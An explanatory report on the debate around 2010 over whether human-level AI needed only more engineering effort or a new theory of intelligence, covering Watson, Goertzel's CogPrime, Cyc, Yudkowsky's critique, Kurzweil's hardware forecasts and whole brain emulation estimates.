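# Engineering effort or missing theory: the debate around 2010 on whether strong AI was achievable

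## What did "strong AI" mean, and what was in dispute around 2010?

Strong artificial intelligence, or strong AI, means a computer system with the general intellectual ability of a human. Nobody had built one by 2010, and few researchers were trying to. Those who thought about it disagreed over what stood in the way. Some believed that computer science already had the methods and lacked only the money, programmers and machines to apply them, which can be called the engineering view. Others held the missing-theory view, that strong AI was possible but no amount of effort would produce it until someone found a basic idea or theory of intelligence that the field lacked. The two sides argued in papers, books and magazines between roughly 2005 and 2013.

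In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of the field, proposed a practical criterion for general ability: machines that reached human level could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He wanted one kind of system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as a person can, rather than a separate machine for each job. Adams, Arel and colleagues adopted this criterion as their goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), because human intelligence varies too much between people for any finer measure to be practical.

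### Searle's sense and the human-level sense

The phrase "strong AI" is older than this debate and originally had a different meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the philosophical claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short restaurant stories, even when the story didn't state the answer. It could answer, for instance, whether a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it.

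Searle disputed the claim that such a program understands the story. He imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He gets so good at following the rules that people outside cannot tell his written answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that no program is sufficient by itself for understanding.

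A machine could be strong AI in either sense without being strong AI in the other. If Schank's program had truly understood its stories, it would have been strong AI in Searle's sense, though it was far from able to do most human jobs. A machine that did every job as well as a person without understanding anything would be strong AI in the human-level sense but not in Searle's. The dispute around 2010 was about ability, so this report uses "strong AI" in the human-level sense unless it mentions Searle.

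Researchers who worked towards that goal in the 2000s mostly preferred the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they contrasted with narrow AI, a system for one kind of task. Adams and colleagues gave IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the classic case of narrow AI. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but its makers could not have applied it to any other problem without rewriting much of it.

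### Whether, what and when

People who argued about strong AI often treated three questions as one: whether it was possible at all, what was still missing, and when it would come.

The oldest question is whether strong AI is possible. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) treats AI as the attempt to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out. On that definition, only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is out of reach. Such proofs exist for other problems. For example, computer scientists accept the proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. No argument about cognition has won similar acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI should fail, which falls well short of a reason to expect success.

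Searle, the mathematician Roger Penrose and others who deny that computation suffices for a mind therefore stand outside the dispute between the engineering and missing-theory views. Both views assume that some program would suffice, and differ over whether anybody knows how to write it. Searle's objection applies to every program; as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts it, he meant to rule out understanding in digital computers "now or in the future". Neither a bigger budget nor a better theory would overcome it if the result was still a program. He also grants from the start that the program performs well, since the answers that leave the room are perfect. When Watson, the IBM quiz machine described below, won on television in 2011, Searle applied the Chinese Room to it in a *Wall Street Journal* piece quoted in the blog post *Just FYI*. The headline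 was "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", which takes the win as given. Penrose's case is different, because he argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could derive, which would be a limit on ability. But that limit would apply to all programs, so it favours neither side.

The remaining dispute was over what human-level AI still required and when it would arrive. John McCarthy, who had helped found the field in the 1950s, summarized the positions in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a text for laymen. He wrote that a few people thought researchers could get there by writing large numbers of programs of the present type and assembling vast stores of facts in the existing languages for expressing knowledge. Most AI researchers, he wrote, believed that the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict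 the date.

McCarthy was not a neutral witness. He thought that the computers of decades earlier had already been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them, which puts him firmly on the missing-theory side. His "few" and "most" are also one man's impression of his colleagues, and he warned readers that not all of his opinions were the consensus. (The surveys of those years asked mainly about dates.)

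He concluded from the need for new ideas that the date of strong AI was unpredictable, not that it was distant, and much of the later confusion concerns this inference. A missing idea might turn up next year or in five centuries, and the missing-theory view gives no particular reason to favour either. Nor does the engineering view imply that strong AI is near, since a job can need nothing new and still need more work than anyone will pay for. But if the methods are known, as the engineering view holds, people can at least present a forecast of money, labour and hardware as a forecast of strong AI.

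### Earlier promises

Researchers in 2010 had heard confident forecasts before. In 1955, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the summer project that gave the field its name. Rapaport quotes their conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and their plan to find out how machines might use language, form concepts and improve themselves. By the late 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers were claiming that their programs could already understand English sentences. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, recalls that AI became the laughing stock of Silicon Valley in the 1980s, when a series of heavily financed start-ups went bankrupt. McCarthy counted disappointed investors among the people who thought AI a bad idea. After that, anyone who said that existing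 methods would succeed with enough funding had to expect skepticism.

### What AI could do in 2010

Markoff called the victory of Watson, a question-answering system, a vindication of the field. Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, the show's biggest all-time winner. According to Information Today's *IBM's Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (2011), the two-game match aired in three episodes from 14 to 16 February 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Part of the margin came from Watson's speed on the buzzer, which it could press within 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high.

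*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system answered a clue. It first analysed the clue's grammar and the type of answer it called for. It then ran many searches over a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works (it had no web access during play) and drew several hundred candidate answers from the results. A quick filter cut these to about a hundred. The system looked for more evidence on each remaining answer, and more than 50 scoring programs rated that evidence in different ways. Suppose the clue is about who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and a sentence in the library states that Ford pardoned Nixon on that day. A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compares who did what to whom rates Nixon higher. Finally, a statistical model trained on old clues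 to weight each scorer merged the ratings into a single confidence for each answer, and Watson buzzed only if the top answer's confidence was high enough.

IBM's Watson is a strong example of what effort could do with known methods. IBM's previous question-answering system, which four people had developed over six years, got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right when it had to answer them all. Some 20 researchers then worked on the problem for about three years and ran more than 5,500 experiments. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of the clues and get about 85% of those right. It combined over 100 techniques, and Ferrucci and colleagues insisted that no one algorithm was responsible for the result. Hardware also mattered. An early version needed two hours per question on a single processor, while the system needed three to five seconds when spread over 2,500 processor cores. IBM (2010) listed the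 full machine at 90 servers, with 2,880 cores and 15 terabytes of memory.

Watson offers some evidence against the particular method described in McCarthy's text, which relies on vast stores of facts in formal languages. Watson used such databases, but it could simply look up the answer in them for fewer than 2% of the clues. Nearly everything else depended on ordinary prose that people had written for other people.

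Watson's limits were equally clear. IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and categories in which the host has to explain a special rule, such as splitting a word into two postal abbreviations and naming the states. A human contestant can learn such a rule from a one-sentence explanation. In the category "U.S. Cities", a clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle, and Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago.

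Adams and colleagues attribute this to Watson's never having passed through Chicago's airports, but David Ferrucci, the project's leader, gave a more convincing explanation in a lecture that June. In his account, as reported in *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), Watson had 14% confidence in Toronto and 11% in Chicago, and would not have answered if the final round had not required it to. It had learned from past games that category titles are poor guides, so it did not treat "U.S. Cities" as a strict condition. Ferrucci's team had tried strict conditions. When Watson kept failing to name a month in a category about months, they limited its answers to the months from January to December, and it then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar, which is Ramadan. People see at once which rule fits which clue, but the team had no general way to give Watson that ability,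 and every patch they wrote could break something else.

Adams and colleagues thought that moving Watson to health care or a call centre would require so much reprogramming that they compared it to brain surgery on a person who changes jobs. That is somewhat too harsh. Ferrucci and colleagues describe how IBM and Carnegie Mellon University adapted the system in a few weeks to the questions of a government-run research competition, raising its accuracy on them from about 35% to over 60%. But these were factual questions too, and people selected and plugged in the new components.

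Systems that learned more and relied less on hand-built parts were still small. An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. The strengths of the connections, called weights, change as the network learns from examples. In March 2010, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues set a record on the standard test of reading handwritten digits, with 35 errors in 10,000 images (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). Their best network had about 7,500 units and 12 million weights, and trained for almost five days on one graphics card. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), even in 2014 a leading network had little more than a million units, while a frog has over ten million neurons.

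How Cireşan and colleagues set their record matters more to the dispute than the record itself. They used a training method they called ancient, left out other groups' refinements, and relied on a bigger network and a faster computer. They suggested that progress in hardware might be more important than progress in algorithms. Reading digits is a very narrow task, and they made no claim about general intelligence. Still, their approach supported a version of the engineering view that McCarthy's description of the "few" does not cover, since it required neither large numbers of programs nor stores of facts. Few people had reason to dwell on this version at the time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the computing used to train notable systems had doubled only about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. Growth became much faster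 from about 2010, but the data show no visible jump at the turning point.

The people who worked openly on general intelligence were a small group at the edge of the AI field. They had held their own AGI conferences since 2008, and in October 2009 some of them met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap. Adams and colleagues, twelve authors from universities, IBM and a few small organisations, published the outcome. They wrote that most of the AI field had turned to narrower goals, and that AGI research had almost as many designs for a general intelligence as researchers. The workshop began without an agreed starting point or destination. Its participants decided to base the roadmap on the development of a child into an adult, with seven test scenarios as milestones. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that many technical and theoretical problems remained, but named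 the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results as the greatest impediment.

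## Could existing methods have been assembled into a general intelligence?

Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the Knoxville roadmap with eleven others, held one of the most explicit versions of the engineering view. He thought that he already had a workable design for strong AI and lacked only the money to build it. He had been refining this design, CogPrime, since about 1996, and parts of it ran in OpenCog, an open-source software framework. In *CogPrime Overview* (2012), Goertzel wrote that human-level AI needed "not a new scientific breakthrough, nor a miracle" but several years of steady work by a medium-sized team, which would then have to raise and educate the finished system.

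Goertzel argued that existing methods had not produced general intelligence because no single algorithm yields it and earlier attempts to combine several had joined them in the wrong way. Separate groups of researchers had developed programs for reasoning, learning and perception on different principles and tuned them for different tasks. The parts of the brain, by contrast, evolved together and depend on one another as closely as the organs of the body. He thought the main missing ingredient was cognitive synergy, in which a system's components help one another so closely that general intelligence emerges from the whole. In *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (2011), Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis, writing only that synergy "may serve as a foundation" for advanced AGI.

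### The CogPrime design

The components of CogPrime share one store of knowledge, the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. A node can stand for an object, a word or a concept, and a link for a relation, such as cats eating mice. Links can also point to other links, so the system can record statements about statements. In one of Goertzel's examples, the statement "Ben Goertzel is incompetent" is limited to the context of golf. Nodes and links also carry truth values, which record how probable a statement is and how reliable that probability is, and attention values, which record how important the item is at the moment and in the long run.

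CogPrime has six types of memory because Goertzel thought that kinds of knowledge differ too much for one method to handle them all efficiently.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) |
| Procedural | How to do things | MOSES, a program that evolves other programs |
| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | An internal simulation of the world |
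| Sensory | What the system perceives | Layered neural networks |
| Attentional | What deserves processing time and memory | ECAN, an artificial economy |
| Intentional | Goals | PLN and ECAN together |

PLN is a set of logical rules for uncertain statements. Given premises with their probabilities, a rule calculates the probability of the conclusion and how far to trust it. MOSES starts with a population of small programs, scores each one on the task, and makes new programs by varying and combining the best. It lowers the scores of longer programs to favour simple solutions.

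The system needs ECAN because no computer could reason about everything in a large store at once. ECAN treats importance as a currency. Goals give currency to the nodes and processes that look likely to serve them, and nodes pass some of it to others that the system has associated with them in the past. The system then concentrates on the nodes that hold the most. In Goertzel's longest example, a teacher asks an agent in a virtual world to build something surprising out of blocks. The agent has learned that new concepts often surprise people, so currency flows to a process that blends old concepts into new ones. Most of the blends are useless, but one is a "car-man", which the agent builds. When a half-finished structure fails, its nodes lose short-term importance but can keep enough long-term importance for the agent to recall them later.

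All these methods work on statements of one form, which Goertzel called cognitive schematics:

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

This means that if the context holds and the agent carries out the procedure, it will reach the goal with a certain probability. A virtual dog might have the goal of pleasing its owner in a context where a stick is lying on the ground and the owner is saying "fetch". It has no procedure, so the system runs MOSES to look for one. Another dog has the goal of getting food and knows that begging has worked before, so it uses PLN to look for a context where begging is likely to work again, probably one with a friendly person in it. When the context, procedure and goal are all known, the system only has to estimate the probability.

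### A small task

Goertzel's clearest illustration of synergy is a robot in a preschool that has to judge whether a new playmate, Bob, will become a regular visitor. The system starts with PLN. It lists the combinations of a logical rule and a stored fact that might help answer the question, estimates each one's chance of success by comparing it with past inferences, and pursues the promising ones. These may raise further questions, which it handles the same way.

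Suppose CogPrime tries everything that looks reasonable and still has no confident answer. A program that could only do logic would have to give up or search through a rapidly growing number of less promising combinations. CogPrime would instead give MOSES lists of people who had and had not become regular visitors, and MOSES would look for a program that tells them apart. It might find that older males wearing ties tend not to come back. This rule does not cover Bob, who is wearing a tuxedo, but CogPrime can translate it into a logical statement. PLN, which could not find the rule itself, can then infer that a tuxedo is similar enough to a tie for the rule to apply.

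The example clearly shows what synergy would add if it worked, but it assumes that the hardest parts are solved. The robot's records already describe visitors by age, sex and clothing, so some other component must have extracted those features from camera images and selected them as worth storing. The system also needs a way to identify promising inferences and to determine when to stop and try something else. Watson's team had a similar problem and could not find a general way to match rules to clues. Goertzel proposed that the system would learn to guide its inferences from its own past ones, which is plausible, but he had no working system that did this across a wide range of problems.

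Goertzel's working systems were modest. In 2007 and 2008 an early version controlled dogs in a virtual world, which learned tricks by imitation and reward and responded to simple commands. He acknowledged that they were nowhere near as intelligent as real dogs. Experiments with a small humanoid robot followed in 2009 and 2010, using what he called an extremely simplistic connection between OpenCog and the software for perception and movement. By late 2010 he estimated that his teams had implemented perhaps 40% of the design. He added that 40% of a brain does not provide 40% of its abilities, and that his teams had chosen which parts to build largely to meet commercial needs.

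That caveat follows from the theory, and it makes the theory hard to test. If intelligence emerges only when all the components work together, then poor results from an incomplete system are no evidence against the design, and good results from PLN or MOSES alone are little evidence for it. Goertzel said in 2012 that the system was hard to test in any meaningful way until nearly all of it was running together. A funder would have had to pay for almost the whole project before learning whether the central idea was right.

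### The price of a toddler

In October 2010, when he had just finished drafting a 900-page book about the design, Goertzel worked out what building it would cost. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines, five people for robotics and five for virtual worlds. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to look after the documentation brought the team to 30. Goertzel himself, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager made 33. He assumed an average cost of $130,000 per person per year:

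33 × $130,000 = $4.29 million a year

Hardware and an office would bring this to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought the same work might cost as little as $10 million outside the United States, or $35 million in Silicon Valley.

The $25 million was for what he called an AGI toddler, an agent that could respond sensibly to requests such as the one about the blocks. His best guess was five years, but he thought it could take anywhere from three to eight. He suspected that getting from the toddler to an adult-level system might not take much longer, but he gave no budget for that stage.

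Goertzel's plan comes to 165 person-years of work. IBM had spent about 60 on Watson, which could only answer quiz questions, so he was proposing to reach the general intelligence of a small child with less than three times as much labour. He had already led a larger team, the 45 people who worked on AGI at his company Webmind between 1998 and 2001, and he valued that work partly for teaching him what not to do. He hoped to see the book in print in 2011, but *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, which seems to be its second half under a new title, came out in March 2014.

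Goertzel admitted that the team would have to solve several research problems the size of a PhD thesis along the way, but he trusted his experience to distinguish the solvable ones from the hopeless ones. This is more than ordinary engineering, since nobody can schedule the solution of an open research problem. It is still compatible with the engineering view as long as none of the problems turns out to require a new basic idea. Developing Watson took more than 5,500 experiments, for example, but this does not imply that IBM had to discover a new theory of language.

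The bigger difficulty is synergy. Goertzel conceded that mathematics could not yet predict how such a complex system would behave, and that he and his colleagues had not built enough of it to settle the matter by experiment. Most of his claims therefore rested on informal argument. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, a shorter account of the design by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, also offered a qualitative argument for it. In 2017, *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* still described the general principles of general intelligence as a question that the AGI theory, cognitive science and mathematics of the time could not answer, and offered only a small step towards an answer.

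So Goertzel was closer to the missing-theory view than he sounded when he said that no breakthrough was needed. He agreed that AI had lacked a basic idea, and he believed that he had found it. Building a machine from known parts would test his unproven theory of what makes a machine intelligent, even if most of the daily work was programming.

### Cyc and hand-entered common sense

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984, relied more purely on effort. Lenat believed that AI programs failed because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people rarely write down, for example that a person can't be in two places at once, or that the dead stay dead. His staff wrote such facts and rules by hand in a formal logical language, and an inference program drew conclusions from them. Given the date of a man's death, for instance, a program with the right rules can conclude that he did not vote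 in a later election. Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it could read ordinary text and learn the rest mostly by itself.

By the middle of the 2000s, Cyc held between two and three million facts and rules, which had taken many hundreds of person-years to write, several times the labour in Goertzel's five-year plan. Cyc is therefore a better test of whether effort suffices, because Lenat actually had the staff and the time. The system found some commercial and government users, but it did not become generally intelligent, and people went on writing its core knowledge by hand. Supporters could still reply that Cyc held too little knowledge, and nobody could refute them because nobody knew how much common sense would be enough.

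### What would have counted as progress

The 2009 roadmap workshop tried to supply the missing standard for measuring progress. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams and colleagues agreed on a goal, Nilsson's criterion that a system be able to learn most paid jobs. They also agreed on a provisional list of requirements, starting with the rule that the system must take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, and on several scenarios in which researchers with different designs could compare their results.

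One scenario is a preschool for robots or virtual agents, in the spirit of Goertzel's toddler. In a sample task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam returns. The agent must then say where Sam thinks the ball is, which requires it to distinguish Sam's beliefs from the facts. Other scenarios include school reading lessons and video games that the system's developers have never seen. In the Wozniak test, named after the co-founder of Apple, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

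The group could not agree on a definition of general intelligence or on the order in which a system should acquire its abilities. Researchers in developmental robotics or deep learning often wanted perception and movement to come first, while those who favoured logic preferred to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have suited some designs better than others, so Adams and colleagues didn't specify one. They listed 14 broad areas of competence and suggested that a system which did well in half of them, across several scenarios, would show very substantial progress. If it did well in 90%, its makers could claim to be close to general intelligence. But they presented these figures as rough judgements and conceded that they had no precise measure of progress.

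Percentages of this kind have a deeper problem. Adams and colleagues quoted Laird and Wray's warning that a design which meets some of the requirements cannot necessarily be extended to meet the others while keeping what it has, and left this problem to individual projects. If Laird and Wray were right, a system with half of the competences might be impossible to extend to the rest. A group that could not tell whether this was true of its own system was poorly placed to know how much engineering remained.

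### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that most of this effort was premature. He worked on the long-term safety of AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which also paid for some of the work on OpenCog. His essay *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes an imaginary world where people can do arithmetic in their heads but don't know how they do it. Engineers there build adding machines by typing in facts, such as that seven plus six is thirteen, and the machines fail on every sum that nobody has entered. Some experts want to enter many more facts. Others want a machine that learns sums by itself, a copy of the brain's circuits, or faster computers. All of them are trying to build an adding machine without understanding addition. Anyone who understood it could write a short program that handled every sum.

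The engineers who type in sums closely resemble the staff of Cyc. The weakness of the analogy is that addition has a short general rule, and intelligence may not. If intelligence consists largely of many separate skills and facts, as Lenat thought, then entering them is laborious but not foolish.

Yudkowsky extended the criticism from stored facts to whole designs in *Dreams of AI Design* (2008). He argued that AI is about explaining mental things in terms of things that are not mental. Someone who says that evidence is whatever justifies a belief has explained nothing, because we have to consult our own sense of justification to know what the sentence means. His example of a real explanation is Bayes's theorem, which states how probable a hypothesis H is once we have observed some evidence E:

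P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose burglars break into a house on 1% of nights. The alarm goes off on 90% of nights with a burglary and on 2% of other nights, so it goes off on 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88% of all nights. The probability of a burglary when the alarm sounds is therefore 0.9 / 2.88, or about 31%. A machine can do this calculation without any feeling of what evidence is. If we then hear that there has been a small earthquake, a burglary becomes less likely again, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Yudkowsky also credited the computer scientist Judea Pearl with explaining this second step, and Pearl's mathematics allows a program to draw that conclusion too.

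According to Yudkowsky, a diagram of boxes with labels such as "memory" and "reasoning" seems to explain intelligence only because readers imagine what their own memory and reasoning would do. He therefore proposed testing AI designs by asking their designers to explain what the system will do, and why, without using humans as an example.

CogPrime passes part of this test. The boxes for PLN and MOSES contain actual algorithms, and we can work out what each will do without imagining ourselves in its place. The essay's extreme example was also someone else's diagrams. But the objection applies to the step from the components to general intelligence. Goertzel expected the right structures, including the system's model of itself, to emerge when the parts worked together closely enough, and Yudkowsky had specifically complained about using "emergence" to connect a box of parts to a box of unexplained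 abilities. Goertzel also supported his design partly by pointing out that the human brain has several memory systems. His other main argument, that one method for all kinds of knowledge would be too slow, doesn't rely on a comparison with humans, but it supports using several methods without showing that these particular ones would together produce a mind.

Goertzel replied in the essay's online discussion that he thought his design was reasonably likely to lead to human-level AI within three to ten years if it had adequate funding. He had no mathematical proof that it would work and no rigorous calculation behind the dates. He wrote that he might be mistaken, but not through any simple error of reasoning. He would consider the work about equally worthwhile if it took five times as long as he estimated, but if it took ten times as long, he would think seriously about other approaches, such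 as brain scanning. He thought the way to settle the question was to build the system, and that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample and $1.5 million a year might be enough.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge of foolishness, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. He wanted to know why the design should produce intelligence, and Goertzel offered only to test whether it did. Their underlying disagreement was over whether researchers must understand why a design would work before building it, or can learn that by building it.

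### What became of the two projects

In 2010, Goertzel thought that all of OpenCog's parts were very likely to work roughly as planned and that the whole system should then reach human-level AI. OpenCog's page on the state of its software in 2025 describes the AtomSpace, the system's shared store, as active, stable and supported. But it lists the main algorithms that were supposed to cooperate through that store (PLN, MOSES and the attention system) among the project's "fossils", experiments that taught the developers something but "turned out to be unworkable".

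This judgement is not necessarily a final verdict on his design. The page names the developer Linas Vepstas as its contact, so the judgement may be his rather than Goertzel's. It also lists a newer version of MOSES, adapted to the AtomSpace, among the unfinished but promising projects. Goertzel never got to run his $25 million experiment as planned. SingularityNET, a company he founded, is developing a successor to OpenCog called Hyperon, but neither system has produced the AGI toddler.

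Cyc has continued as a specialised commercial product since Lenat died in 2023. It never reached the stage he had hoped for, in which it would learn most of what it needed by reading.

Yudkowsky was therefore right to doubt that either project was close to strong AI. But his claim that builders first need a deep understanding of how intelligence works has held up less well. *Dreams of AI Design* also mocked people who build a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and are shocked when nothing much happens. By 2026 the most general AI systems were large neural networks. Their designers understood the procedure that trained them, but could not explain in the detail he had asked for how the trained networks reasoned. Nobody had first worked out a theory of concepts or common sense and built it in. The success of these networks also gives little support to Goertzel's plan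 to join separate algorithms for separate kinds of memory, or to Lenat's project, whose staff spent decades writing down by hand the sort of knowledge that the networks picked up from ordinary text.

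## Could faster computers or a copied brain replace a theory of intelligence?

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether people could build a mind before they understood one. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to start from the one working example, the human brain. He expected engineers to learn how it functions, region by region, as computers and brain scanners improved. Others hoped to copy a brain so exactly that nobody would need to know how it thinks.

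### Kurzweil's arithmetic

In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil recalled that critics of his earlier forecasts had told him that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would end, that software was "stuck in the mud", and that the brain was too complicated. He wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to answer these objections.

Ray Kurzweil thought that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every year, and that the pace was increasing because cheaper computers attract more investment. He extended this "law of accelerating returns" to technology in general. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his forecast that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

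To get from this trend to a date for strong AI, Kurzweil needed to know how fast the brain computes. One of his estimates came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had studied the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. Moravec judged from his own work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the nerve cells that do this work, so he calculated:

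10,000,000 × 100 × 75,000 = 7.5 × 10¹³, or roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second

A simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, suggested 10¹⁵ calculations a second. To be cautious, Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ as the rate needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does without following every cell. He thought copying a particular person, including their memories, would take about 10¹⁹, because the computer would have to track 10¹⁴ connections, each of which can act about 200 times a second, and make about a thousand calculations each time. The lower figures assume that the rest of the brain does much the same kind of work as the retina or the cerebellum, but nobody knew whether it does.

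Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s and a $1,000 machine to do so around 2020. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, with good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

His date of 2045 is for a larger change, the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition. He calculated that $1,000 would by then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would add 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity each year. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, have a total capacity of 10²⁶, so the machines added in one year would have a billion times the capacity of humanity.

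Kurzweil thought that mistakes in these estimates hardly mattered. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he supposed, hardware growth would make up the difference in about eight years. But he accepted that hardware alone was not sufficient. His schedule for the software relied on the yearly doubling in the resolution of brain scans, and on working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. From these he concluded that scientists would understand all the regions in detail within two decades. This argument is much weaker than the one about hardware, because doubling the resolution of scans doesn't necessarily double what scientists understand about the brain.

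### How close was the hardware in 2010?

According to TOP500's *November 2010* (2010), the official ranking of supercomputers, the fastest machine of late 2010 was Tianhe-1A in Tianjin. It performed 2.57 petaflop/s, or 2.57 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, on the standard test. If we treat one such operation as one of Kurzweil's calculations, which is only roughly right, then his figure for the brain was

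10¹⁶ ÷ (2.57 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.9

times what Tianhe-1A could do. The shortfall was small, and on Moravec's estimate there was none.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, mostly arrived at much higher figures in *Whole Brain Emulation*, where they studied what copying a brain would take. They distinguished eleven levels of detail at which a computer might copy one, and estimated the computing power needed for most of them.

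| Estimate | What the computer reproduces | Operations per second | Multiple of Tianhe-1A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | The work of each brain region | 10¹⁶ | 3.9 |
| Kurzweil | One person's brain, connection by connection | 10¹⁹ | 3,900 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.4 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | Individual neurons and the signals they fire | 10¹⁸ | 390 |
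| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | Voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 3.9 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in the neurons as well | 10²⁵ | 3.9 billion |

The level 4 figure looks ten times too low. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations for each and a thousand time steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second. They warn that all their numbers are rough and debatable.

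They also estimated when a computer costing $1 million could run each level. For level 5 they gave 2033 if supercomputers kept improving at their recent pace, and 2068 if progress followed the trend for ordinary computers. The earlier date is too early even on their own assumptions, because they counted from Roadrunner, a supercomputer that cost about $100 million. They expected performance per dollar to grow tenfold every 3.7 years, so the hundredfold difference in price adds more than seven years to the estimate.

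The machines arrived more or less on time. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, as Kurzweil had forecast, and the American Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. By his figure, the hardware for human intelligence has existed for about fifteen years, so speed was not the only obstacle.

### Copying a brain without explaining it

Whole brain emulation is an attempt to replace understanding with measurement. The term comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run programs written for an old one by imitating the old machine's processor and memory step by step. The emulator's author doesn't have to know how each program works. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed treating the brain the same way.

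Technicians would first scan the brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing them with electron microscopes. Most of the experts at the institute's workshop in Oxford in May 2007 thought the images would need to show details 5 nanometres across in slices 50 nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) Images of a whole human brain at about this resolution would fill roughly a billion terabytes, even after compression.

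Software would then correct distortions in the images, trace the branches of each neuron from slice to slice, and find the synapses, the contacts through which neurons influence one another. It would also have to identify the type of each cell and estimate the strength of each connection from its appearance. The result would be a database of the brain's parts and their properties.

Finally, a computer would run the simulation by calculating each part's next state from its present state and incoming signals, thousands of times per simulated second. The brain would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected these to take only a small fraction of the computing.

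They thought this could succeed without a theory of thought because the rules are local. A neuron responds to the signals that reach it, whatever the brain as a whole is thinking about. If the database and the rules are accurate, intelligence should appear in the simulation as it does in the brain, even if the programmers can't explain it.

How much researchers would have to understand to emulate a brain depends on the level of detail. At level 1, the program consists of perhaps a few hundred modules, and its author must know what each one does, which is the problem Goertzel and his colleagues faced. At level 10, the computer simulates individual molecules. The physics is familiar, but the calculation would require 10⁴³ operations per second. The workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two participants thought a first emulation might need level 8 or 9.

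This compromise requires what physicists call scale separation, meaning that events on a small scale affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler rule can capture. Computers have this property, since we can predict what a program does from its ones and zeros without following the electrons, but turbulent water does not. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know which the brain resembles, and admitted that emulation would be infeasible if no suitable scale existed. Experiments had already shown that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision. These results make level 3 look doubtful, but they don't rule out levels 4 to 6, which include every neuron.

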